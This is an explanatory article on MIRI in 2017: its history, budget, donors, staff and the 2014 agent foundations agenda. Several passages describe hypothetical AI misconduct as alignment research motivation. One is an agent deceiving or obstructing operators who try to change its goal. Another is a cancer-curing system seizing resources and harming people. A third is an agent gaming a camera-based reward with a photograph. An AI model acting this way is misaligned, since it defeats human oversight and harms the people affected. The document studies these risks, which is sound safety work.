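# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017: budget, staff and agent foundations research

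## What was MIRI, and what was it trying to do?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. In 2017 it had a budget of roughly $2 million and spent most of it on a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists. They used mostly mathematical theory to study how people could build a machine smarter than themselves and have good reason to trust it. Outsiders found the work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation and MIRI's largest institutional funder in 2017, reviewed the research at length in 2016 and was sceptical of it. In October 2017 it nonetheless awarded MIRI $3.75 million, by far the largest contribution the institute had received.

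### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the idea that machine intelligence will at some point overtake human intelligence and change the world faster than anyone can foresee. At first they wanted to make this happen sooner. Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, traces this aim to an assumption that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky examined the assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to making such a machine safe, a problem it then called "Friendly AI".

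The change of mind was probably more gradual than that date suggests. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's early tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which included both building AI and making it safe. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by the institute on the safety problem from as early as 2001, when very few others were giving it much attention.

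For about a decade the institute's main work was writing and persuasion. From 2006 it co-hosted the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and in 2009 used them to start LessWrong, a community blog where the institute later found many of its recruits. The investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. But in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, published an essay explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI's research in 2016.

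The institute took its later shape under Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011. In 2012 it handed its courses in reasoning to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and that December Singularity University bought the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became MIRI on 30 January 2013. It deliberately chose a bland name because researchers had said they would feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

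MIRI was left with research, and in April 2013 it decided which kind to do. MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently expanded its own outreach and a centre at Cambridge was starting to do the same, both with a prestige that MIRI could not match. It also cut back on surveys of existing ideas and on studies of how AI might develop. Within Friendly AI research, it chose to focus on problems that a mathematician could start on immediately, rather than those that nobody could yet state clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values.

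The reasons MIRI gave were largely practical. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas a mathematician could work on a well-posed problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each for four to eight people, and MIRI preferred to run several of them rather than hire before it knew what worked. These reasons explain why mathematics suited a small institute with little money. They don't show that mathematics was the most important part of the problem, which MIRI argued at length only in its research agenda of December 2014.

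Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2017, came in through those workshops. By his own account in *Introductions* (Soares 2015), he attended his first in December 2013 while working at Google, got a job offer soon afterwards, and wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers over the next year. Muehlhauser left for a research position at GiveWell, and Soares became executive director on 1 June 2015, with growing the research team as a top priority. Yudkowsky stayed on as a researcher. In a 2015 essay on its approach, MIRI counted three people on the research team.

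### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Much of MIRI's support came from people in or near *effective altruism*, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to put their money or working time where it will do the most good. Some give to public health in poor countries, and some to animal welfare. Others think the largest stakes lie in disasters that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they rank AI high among them.

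Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, shares that outlook. It picks causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged that AI risk did extremely well on importance, well on neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability, and announced a larger bet on it that year than on any of Open Philanthropy's other focus areas. MIRI was an obvious candidate for funding because it was one of the few organisations that worked on the subject full time.

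Open Philanthropy counted MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and outside mainstream academia. MIRI's work was hard to evaluate because its papers often fell between established fields, and few referees were available who knew both the mathematics and the reasons for doing it. This difficulty shows up in nearly everything written about MIRI in 2016 and 2017, including the criticism.

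### Agents, goals and the alignment problem

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. MIRI's 2015 essay gives a deliberately crude sketch of how one works. The agent builds a model of the world from what it observes and uses it to predict what would happen under each available plan. It then ranks these outcomes and carries out a plan that leads to a highly ranked one. A chess program does roughly this, but only within a game of chess.

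Theorists usually write the ranking as a *utility function*, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent is seldom sure what an action will lead to, so it weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. For an action *a* that total, the expected utility, is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*.

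Problems arise when the designer leaves something out of U. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. Suppose that U is 1 if the box arrives and 0 if it does not, and that going round the vase works 95 times in 100 while going straight through it works 96 times. The expected utilities are 0.95 and 0.96, so the robot breaks the vase without any malfunction. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a real room also has electrical sockets, walls and people in it, and nobody can list everything that a robot should leave alone.

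*Deep learning* is the method behind most of the progress in AI during the 2010s. It is a branch of machine learning, the general name for programs that improve from data. Engineers set up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units in layers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the strength of the connections over many examples until the output is good enough. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. In 2015, MIRI complained that researchers were pushing these networks further without a theory of why they worked so well or a solid idea of what went on inside them, though it granted that many people were working on both.

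AI systems in 2017 were narrow. A program that played Go at champion level could do nothing else. An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be a machine with what *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* calls "intelligence", the relatively general problem-solving capacity behind human reasoning, planning and science. MIRI made no strong claim about when AGI would arrive, and thought its research was worth doing whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred.

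The *alignment problem* is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an imagined system, far cleverer than any person, that is told to cure cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the living world and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its designers wanted a cure without anything bad happening along the way, but they didn't state that condition because any person would have understood it. A machine clever enough to work out what they meant would not necessarily act on it, just as people who know that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraceptives.

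Greater ability makes the problem worse on this account. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an agent whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to take resources that people are using. It also has a reason to deceive or obstruct operators who try to change its goal, because it would then stop pursuing the old one. The argument depends heavily on the agent planning towards a fixed goal and being very good at it, so it applies much less to a system that only labels photographs.

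### The bet and its rival

MIRI's central bet was that people must understand systems this powerful in principle before building them, and that ordinary AI research would not provide that understanding in time. Testing alone would not be enough, because a strong search process can succeed in ways that nobody thought to test. MIRI's favourite example was a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was set to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. MIRI cited Claude Shannon's work on chess as a model of what theory can do. In 1950 he described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, 46 years before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Chess is a favourable case, though, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application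 came before the theory.

The rival view was that safety research goes best when it stays close to current machine learning, where experiments can show researchers that they are wrong. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues argued that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and that it was usually more productive to start with practical problems in modern systems. Four of the paper's six authors were also the technical advisors who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, which itself leaned toward the same view. The 2016 reviewers were therefore well informed, but most of them already favored a different approach from MIRI's.

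### Chronology, December 2014 to December 2017

Open Philanthropy's sceptical review of MIRI dates from 2016 and came with a $500,000 grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that usually supplies Open Philanthropy's money, dates that grant to August 2016 in its record *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It dates the larger grant, of $3.75 million, to October 2017, fourteen months later, though readers often treat the review and the larger grant as one event. The list uses dates from Timelines where the organisations' own pages give none.

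- **23 December 2014:** MIRI releases its first research agenda, which it renames "Agent Foundations" in 2016.
- **2–5 January 2015:** MIRI staff attend a conference in Puerto Rico that brings leading academics into the discussion of AI risk.
- **1 June 2015:** Soares succeeds Muehlhauser as executive director.
- **May 2016:** MIRI says that it will split its research and add a programme on machine learning.
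- **27 July 2016:** MIRI announces the machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".
- **August 2016:** Open Philanthropy, its review complete, awards MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.
- **6 September 2016:** MIRI (2016) makes the award public and reports a strong chance of renewal.
- **12 September 2016:** MIRI releases "Logical Induction", its best-known paper.
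- **Early 2017:** MIRI begins to keep many of its new results private, as MIRI (2018) later explained.
- **4 July 2017:** MIRI says that it will do little work on the machine learning agenda over the next year.
- **7 July 2017:** Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, publishes his doubts about the largest part of the 2014 agenda.
- **October 2017:** Open Philanthropy awards MIRI $3.75 million over three years.
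- **8 November 2017:** MIRI announces the new award in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).
- **1 December 2017:** MIRI opens its annual fundraiser.

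## How much did MIRI spend in 2017, who paid, and whom did it employ?

MIRI spent $2,123,167 in 2017, according to its Form 990 (the annual tax return for American charities) in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It took in $5.9 million and finished the year with roughly ten research staff. When it opened its fundraiser on 1 December, with a month left in the year, it estimated its 2017 spending at about $1.9 million.

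### Spending

MIRI's own figures for 2014 and 2015 come from MIRI (2016), the post that opened its fundraiser in September 2016, and those for 2016 and 2017 come from MIRI (2017), the post that opened its next fundraiser. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. For MIRI, they are a fair measure of its reserves.

| Year | Spending, MIRI's figure | Spending, tax return | Contributions, tax return | Net assets at year's end |
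| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $950,000 | $947,787 | $1,237,556 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $1,652,563 | $1,584,114 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | $1,764,736 | $2,277,661 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | about $1.9 million (December estimate) | $2,123,167 | $5,846,451 | $7,646,931 |

The two sets of spending figures agree closely until 2017. Spending that year rose from its 2016 level by about 10% according to MIRI's December estimate and 20% according to the tax returns.

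In September 2016 MIRI expected to spend $2–2.2 million in 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, from April 2017, gave a range of $2.1–2.5 million, with $2.25 million as the best single guess. Against that guess, spending of $1.9 million looked like a shortfall of $350,000. MIRI attributed this to staff turnover. Pay was its biggest expense, and the team had grown less than budgeted because more researchers left than usual.

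On the tax return, the shortfall is only about $127,000, or 6%, and the total falls inside both forecast ranges. MIRI later put the year's spending at "just below $2.1M", slightly below the bottom of the April range. It still named the departure of the researchers on its machine learning agenda as the largest deviation from budget. Turnover probably reduced spending, but by less than suggested by the December estimate, which was off by more than an average month's spending.

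Wages made up about 55% of MIRI's spending. The three paid officers cost $301,064 including benefits, almost the same as in 2016. Yudkowsky's salary was $125,000, chief operating officer Malo Bourgon's was $79,411, and Soares's was $70,000. Salaries for everyone else rose by about a third, to $864,521, which accounted for more than half of the year's increase in spending. MIRI had planned to spend less on events because it was holding more internal research retreats and fewer gatherings like its 2015 summer workshops and 2016 colloquium series. Its accounting bills rose because its revenue had passed $2 million.

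### Income

In May, an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced it as the largest donation the institute had ever received. Open Philanthropy paid a larger sum in October, the first $1.25 million of a three-year grant that it intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Including these two sums, MIRI had raised around $3.16 million by the start of December, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the version of the fundraiser post on the Effective Altruism Forum. All other donors had therefore given about $900,000.

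The December fundraiser nearly doubled the year's total. MIRI had set targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) gives a final count of $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. (MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341 donors for the same drive, without explaining the difference.) A year earlier, MIRI's fundraiser had brought in $589,248 from 251 donors and missed its basic target. Between the two drives, the number of donors rose 43% and the average gift roughly tripled, to about $7,000.

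A few donors account for most of that change. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the month. The bitcoin investors Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden gave $367,575 and $59,251, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on risks to humanity's survival, gave $100,000. Together with a $300,000 match from three poker players, these gifts come to almost $1.6 million, or 64% of the drive. The remaining $914,000 would have been enough on its own to pass MIRI's second target. Of that, $631,595 came from 42 people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each.

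The match was part of a wider challenge in which Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, all professional poker players, offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations dollar for dollar. They worked with Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raises money for charities. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017), donors could give through the challenge's website, or give to MIRI directly and email the receipt. MIRI's donors reached its $300,000 matching cap within two weeks. The *EA Newsletter* (2018) reported that the whole challenge raised $4.5 million and that MIRI was one of five charities to receive more than $500,000, which is consistent with $300,000 from donors and $300,000 from the players.

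The players' $300,000 is the only measurable part of the challenge's effect. The challenge may also have led other people to give more or sooner. It is hard to say how much this added, because donors gave MIRI far more that month than they needed to claim the full match, and cryptocurrency prices were booming at the time.

Some of these sums are easy to count twice. MIRI included the match in its fundraiser total, along with the gifts from Buterin and the others. Only the first instalment of the $3.75 million grant belongs to 2017. Adding the whole grant would bring the year's contributions to more than $8 million, far above what MIRI reported on its tax return. The October instalment also happens to equal the fundraiser's highest target, but the target concerned donations on top of Open Philanthropy's money. Counted once each, the contributions look like this:

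| Source | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, first instalment (October) | $1.25 million |
| Anonymous donation in ether (May) | $1.01 million |
| All other gifts, January to November | about $0.90 million |
| December fundraiser, including the match | $2.50 million |
| Remainder | about $0.19 million |
| **Total contributions** | **$5.85 million** |

MIRI later gave the year's total as $5,849,500, within about $3,000 of the tax return. The remainder in the table is that total minus the other rows. Some of it may be money that donors sent in the last days of December and MIRI processed in January, and some is rounding. Interest, sales of assets and other small items added $91,000, bringing total revenue to $5,937,897.

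MIRI's figures for cryptocurrency donations are slightly inconsistent. MIRI reported receiving 66% of its December fundraiser in cryptocurrency, which is about $1.65 million. Adding the May donation gives $2.66 million, or roughly 45% of the year's contributions, but MIRI gave the share as about 42% in its review of the year. The four largest cryptocurrency gifts alone account for almost exactly that lower share, so MIRI probably left out the smaller ones.

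By either count, holders of cryptocurrency gave MIRI about twice as much in 2017 as Open Philanthropy did. The first instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant made up 21% of the year's total. Without the big cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, about 50% more than in 2016. It had 745 separate contributors that year, up 38%.

### Reserves and the fundraising targets

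MIRI set its targets based on how much money it wanted to hold at the beginning of 2019. It measured this as *runway*, or how long its reserves would last at its planned rate of spending. It had aimed for 12 months in earlier years, but in 2017 it decided that 18 months suited its larger size.

It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if hiring went to plan. Write R for its reserves before the fundraiser. With Open Philanthropy's next instalment of $1.25 million, and no other gifts, its reserves at the start of 2019 would be

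R + $1.25 million − $2.8 million.

MIRI estimated that this would last about nine months. At the 2019 spending rate, nine months would cost $2.6 million and 18 months would cost $5.25 million, so to cover 18 months, donors had to supply roughly another $2.6 million before 2019 began. MIRI assumed that a third of that, about $875,000, would arrive during the December fundraiser. That was close to the fundraiser's middle target of $850,000, which MIRI described as enough to fund its full two-year plan.

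By the same arithmetic, raising the basic target of $625,000 in December would imply $1.9 million by 2019 and reserves of $4.5 million, enough for 18 months at $3 million a year. That annual spending is only slightly more than the 2018 budget, so MIRI warned that if it reached only the basic target, it would probably have to slow or stop its growth in 2019. The highest target allowed for adding staff about twice as fast as planned, or for paying them more.

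MIRI left large surprise donations out of the calculation because it thought it unwise to rely on them. Several then arrived within the month. At the end of the year, its net assets were $7.65 million, enough to cover its planned budgets for both 2018 and 2019 with $1.3 million left over, even without further donations. Net assets had grown by $4.5 million, but income had exceeded spending for the year by only $3.8 million. Most of the difference probably came from a rise in the value of assets MIRI already held, including cryptocurrency.

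MIRI had partly expected this. In its December appeal, it told long-standing donors that 2017 might be a better year than usual to support other projects because it already had so much runway, though it knew of no better use for the money. Its difficulty by then was finding people to hire.

### Who worked there

In September 2016 MIRI employed seven technical research staff, six of them research fellows and one an assistant research fellow. Two more researchers had signed on, and six people worked with MIRI as research associates or interns, for a total of fifteen.

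The count of seven leaves out two people who could reasonably be listed as MIRI researchers. Soares contributed to the technical research but mainly ran the organisation. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, a project on forecasting the development of AI, was left out because her work was funded separately.

MIRI reported the following staff changes during 2017. Each date is when MIRI announced the change, so the person had joined or left somewhat earlier.

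| Person | Change | MIRI's announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Eisenstat | joined as research fellow | 30 April 2017 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | joined as research fellow | 30 April 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | joined as full-time researcher | 25 July 2017 |
| Abram Demski | joined as full-time researcher | 25 July 2017 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | left | 25 July 2017 |
| Jessica Taylor | left | 25 July 2017 |
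| Jesse Liptrap | joined as engineer | 1 December 2017 |
| Nick Tarleton | joined as engineer | 1 December 2017 |

The date of Taylor's departure is known fairly closely, because MIRI's April update described her as still working with Eisenstat and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant. Her departure and LaVictoire's also weakened the machine learning agenda.

MIRI started with seven research staff, gained six and lost two, which gives eleven at the end of the year. This assumes that nobody else left and that the six include the two people who had signed on in 2016. If those two joined separately, the total could be as high as thirteen. MIRI's hiring plan suggests a slightly lower number, around ten, because MIRI expected about ten new hires to roughly double its research staff.

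Part-time and shared posts also make the researchers harder to count. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow, had taken on a second affiliation that year with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so he could be counted as one researcher or as part of one. MIRI counted its engineers as research staff, but they would not appear in a count of people who proved theorems or wrote papers.

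If MIRI averaged nine researchers over the year, a plausible number, its total spending came to about $236,000 per researcher. With seven researchers the figure would be $303,000, and with eleven it would be $193,000. These figures are much higher than a typical salary because they include offices, events and the staff who ran the organisation. The nine-researcher figure is close to the one in MIRI's earlier long-term plan, in which 13 to 17 researchers would cost $3–4 million a year, or a little over $230,000 each.

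The cost of adding a researcher is less certain. When Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant in 2016, it thought $1.5 million a year would allow MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each, though some of the money might have gone to existing costs. Under MIRI's December 2017 plan, spending would rise from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019 with ten more people, or about $140,000 per hire. This figure may be lower partly because anyone who joined during 2019 would draw only part of a year's pay, and existing overheads would not have to grow in proportion to the team.

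### From a fixed team to rapid hiring

In September 2016 MIRI intended to stop growing at some point, probably once it had 13 to 17 technical researchers and enough money to operate for two years. By December 2017 it had dropped that ceiling and wanted to hire about ten new research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. It now believed it could keep finding important work for as many skilled people as it could recruit.

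Part of the reason was that MIRI's senior staff had come to think AGI more likely to arrive soon, as MIRI reported in April 2017. They pointed to the money and talent moving into AI, and to leading laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI now stating AGI as their goal. They were also struck by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Within months, Go programs had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best, and MIRI saw no large conceptual advance behind the jump. It concluded that AI might need fewer new ideas than expected to rival people in other fields.

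This was a modest shift. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, and collectively they still assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035. But if AGI did come early, it was more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day. Research also had to produce results sooner to be useful. MIRI therefore began to explore new work that involved programming and experiments, alongside its mathematics.

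In its longer argument, MIRI worked backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity should not settle its long-term course in a hurry, so it needs a stable period in which to think. Humanity must first end the period in which AI could cause a catastrophe at any time, and that will take some powerful new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The AGI should be no more capable than those tasks require, because extra ability makes alignment harder. Its developers should understand what each part of the system is doing, and their project should be careful and have a lead over its rivals.

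MIRI thought that most ways of building AGI would not allow such understanding without years of delay, so somebody had to steer the field towards the ones that would. It placed its own research in this last step. It offered the chain of steps as the most plausible story assuming that things turn out well, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. The chain is also little help in deciding what kind of staff MIRI needed, since a reader could accept every step and conclude that it should hire more mathematicians.

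MIRI had a more practical reason to hire engineers. Until then, it had needed researchers who could work very independently and who, it later said, also had to share its research taste very closely. Few people met both conditions. Engineers could implement experiments that others on the team had proposed, so MIRI could recruit from a much larger pool, and the year's donations meant it could afford to hire them. It told applicants that it would generally pay excellent candidates with the right skills whatever salary they needed, and that it looked above all for programming ability and agreement with its values.

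Outsiders could do little to check whether ten more people would be productive, because MIRI had decided to keep the exploratory work private until at least late 2017. It did so partly because some of the work might help others build AGI sooner. MIRI also warned that most experiments fail. Donors who funded the expansion were therefore relying on MIRI's judgement more than those who had funded its published mathematics.

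The first two engineers were Liptrap and Tarleton. Liptrap held a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google working on its Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, a search start-up, and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme. MIRI had also run summer trials in which programmers trained as research engineers, and it hired one of them. It then recruited more slowly than its plan required, and late in 2018 it reported that it had gained two research staff towards its goal of ten.

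## What problems did the 2014 agent foundations agenda set?

MIRI released its first research agenda in December 2014. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, wrote it around three questions. How can people build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they make sure the agent helps them correct the mistakes that its first versions will contain? And how can they specify goals worth pursuing? MIRI's researchers went into more detail in six supporting papers, listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The last version of the agenda dates from July 2016, according to MIRI's *Revisions*. The agenda appeared in a book in May 2017.

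Most of the agenda is about reliability, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). Soares and Fallenstein wanted complete and principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making, and they divided the work into four topics: world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Work on it led to MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction.

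### How Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems using four tests, including that a problem be tractable, uncrowded and focused. A problem was tractable if researchers could make progress on it immediately, without a design for smarter-than-human AI. It was uncrowded if few people already worked on it. This test excluded program verification, the use of proofs to check that software meets its specification, although they thought it crucial. A problem was focused if solving it would help people align AI systems in particular, not just make them more capable.

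The last test was whether the problem was too dangerous to leave to future AI systems. An automated engineer with poor vision could still help improve computer vision, but people could not safely rely on a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons.

These tests strongly shaped the agenda. Reliability got the most space because it produced the most questions that researchers could start on, not because it was the most important of the three challenges. Of the tests, focus is the one the HRAD topics pass least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, and that progress on them might help anyone build a more capable system. They replied that developers might well build smarter-than-human AI with methods they barely understood, but were unlikely to align it that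 way.

The 2014 agenda used "formal understanding" to mean an exact statement of the problem a system has to solve, together with an account of why that particular system should solve it. Theorists can work on the statement before the system exists, but the account has to wait until afterward. The agenda used chess as its example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

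In 1950, Shannon described how a chess player could in principle find the best move. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards through this tree from the wins and losses at its tips. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can explain what a practical shortcut, such as counting the pieces, is supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar in-principle method for an agent acting in the real world.

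### World-models

The closest thing to it was a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes it as a game. A predictor receives a stream of 0s and 1s from its environment and has to forecast the next digit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the stream. Simpler explanations should count for more, so a program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each time a digit arrives, the predictor throws out every program that got it wrong and bases its next forecast on the weights of those that remain.

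Suppose the stream so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a 16/17 (94%) probability that the next digit is 0. In the full version, called *Solomonoff induction*, infinitely many programs fit, and no computer could run them all. It is still useful as an ideal, because Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its forecasts converge on the true probabilities for any source of data whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

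Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets a reward along with each observation. It considers every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead and uses Solomonoff's weights to work out the expected reward of each. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process. Soares thought that if real machines faced the problem AIXI solves, building general intelligence would come down to finding good approximations of AIXI.

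Real machines face a different problem from AIXI because they are part of the world they act on. AIXI is outside its environment, and only receives observations and rewards from it and sends back actions. Soares gives the example of a box containing ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or it can crack the box's code and take all ten. Cracking the code takes an enormous amount of computation, which heats up the agent's hardware, and the box destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat. Whether the agent should try therefore depends on what its hardware does during the computation. Hutter's framework cannot represent this, because in it an agent's computation affects the world only through the agent's actions.

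An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because the true environment is one of the programs it runs. An engineer could make it more practical by restricting it to programs that take at most a million steps between observations. But running all of them would take the predictor more than a million steps, so any program that simulates a universe containing the predictor would also take more than a million. The predictor would therefore give zero probability to every universe in which it could exist.

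*Naturalized induction* is the problem of restating Solomonoff's game for an agent that is part of its environment. The set of hypotheses should contain only worlds in which the agent exists, but nobody had defined what it means for a world to contain a given program. It is also unclear how to score an agent that can build a new sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict. Preferring simplicity also requires a measure of how simple a possible reality is. Soares could not yet say how to approach any of these questions.

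AIXI's rewards raise another difficulty. Suppose designers reward an agent whenever its camera shows smiling faces. An agent as good at collecting rewards as AIXI would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. The designers care about what happens in the world, so they need to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its camera feed.

Soares picked the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which avoids all philosophical questions about what people value. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model of the world is a program it has learned, and nothing in that program is labeled "carbon". The designers might write a routine that finds carbon in a model built out of atoms, but the agent may later switch to a more accurate model built out of quantum fields. Atoms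 in that model are rough patterns with many borderline cases, so the old routine may count the wrong thing or find nothing to count.

Soares and Fallenstein called this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of basic things a theory assumes to exist. A solution would find whatever the goal refers to in any model the agent came to use. The only study Soares knew of was a preliminary one by Peter de Blanc in 2011.

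### Decision theory

An agent with a perfect model of the world would still have to choose what to do. To use the expected utility formula, it must compare what would happen under each of its possible actions. But a program in a given state takes exactly one action, so somebody has to specify what the world would be like if it took the others.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that know they run identical programs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

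| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Causal decision theory*, the standard theory among academics, tells an agent to consider only what its action would cause. Neither agent can influence the other here, so the first agent assumes some fixed probability *p* that the second will cooperate. Its expected payoffs are then

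cooperate: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*

defect: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting is one point better whatever the value of *p*. Both agents follow this reasoning and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each.

Soares and Fallenstein say the mistake is to hold *p* fixed while the agent's own action varies. Two copies of a deterministic program in the same situation must do the same thing, so the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperating can be better even if the copy is imperfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 2*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI system could end up in this position with its own programmers, who might know its code well enough to predict it.

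Many decision theorists hold that it is rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against a perfect copy, because defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could reprogram one agent after the copying should make it defect. But someone writing the program that both agents will run should make it cooperate, and an AI designer is closer to that position.

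The agent could instead treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do. *Evidential decision theory* works this way and recommends cooperating with a copy, but it gets other cases wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal and may then write to ask for $100 million. The researcher writes only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

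Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. But paying can't change whether the scandal has happened. An agent that always pays loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the other 0.4%, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

Soares and Fallenstein saw more promise in Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, illustrate it with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential agents who see heads refuse, because by then paying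 gains them nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $45 on average.

UDT still needs an answer to the question that the copy raised. If an agent's program gave an output that it does not in fact give, what else would be different? Soares and Fallenstein called an answer a *logical counterfactual*. People can imagine a wet day as dry without contradicting themselves, but a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Supposing it to be different is like supposing that 7 is even, and in ordinary logic anything follows from such a contradiction.

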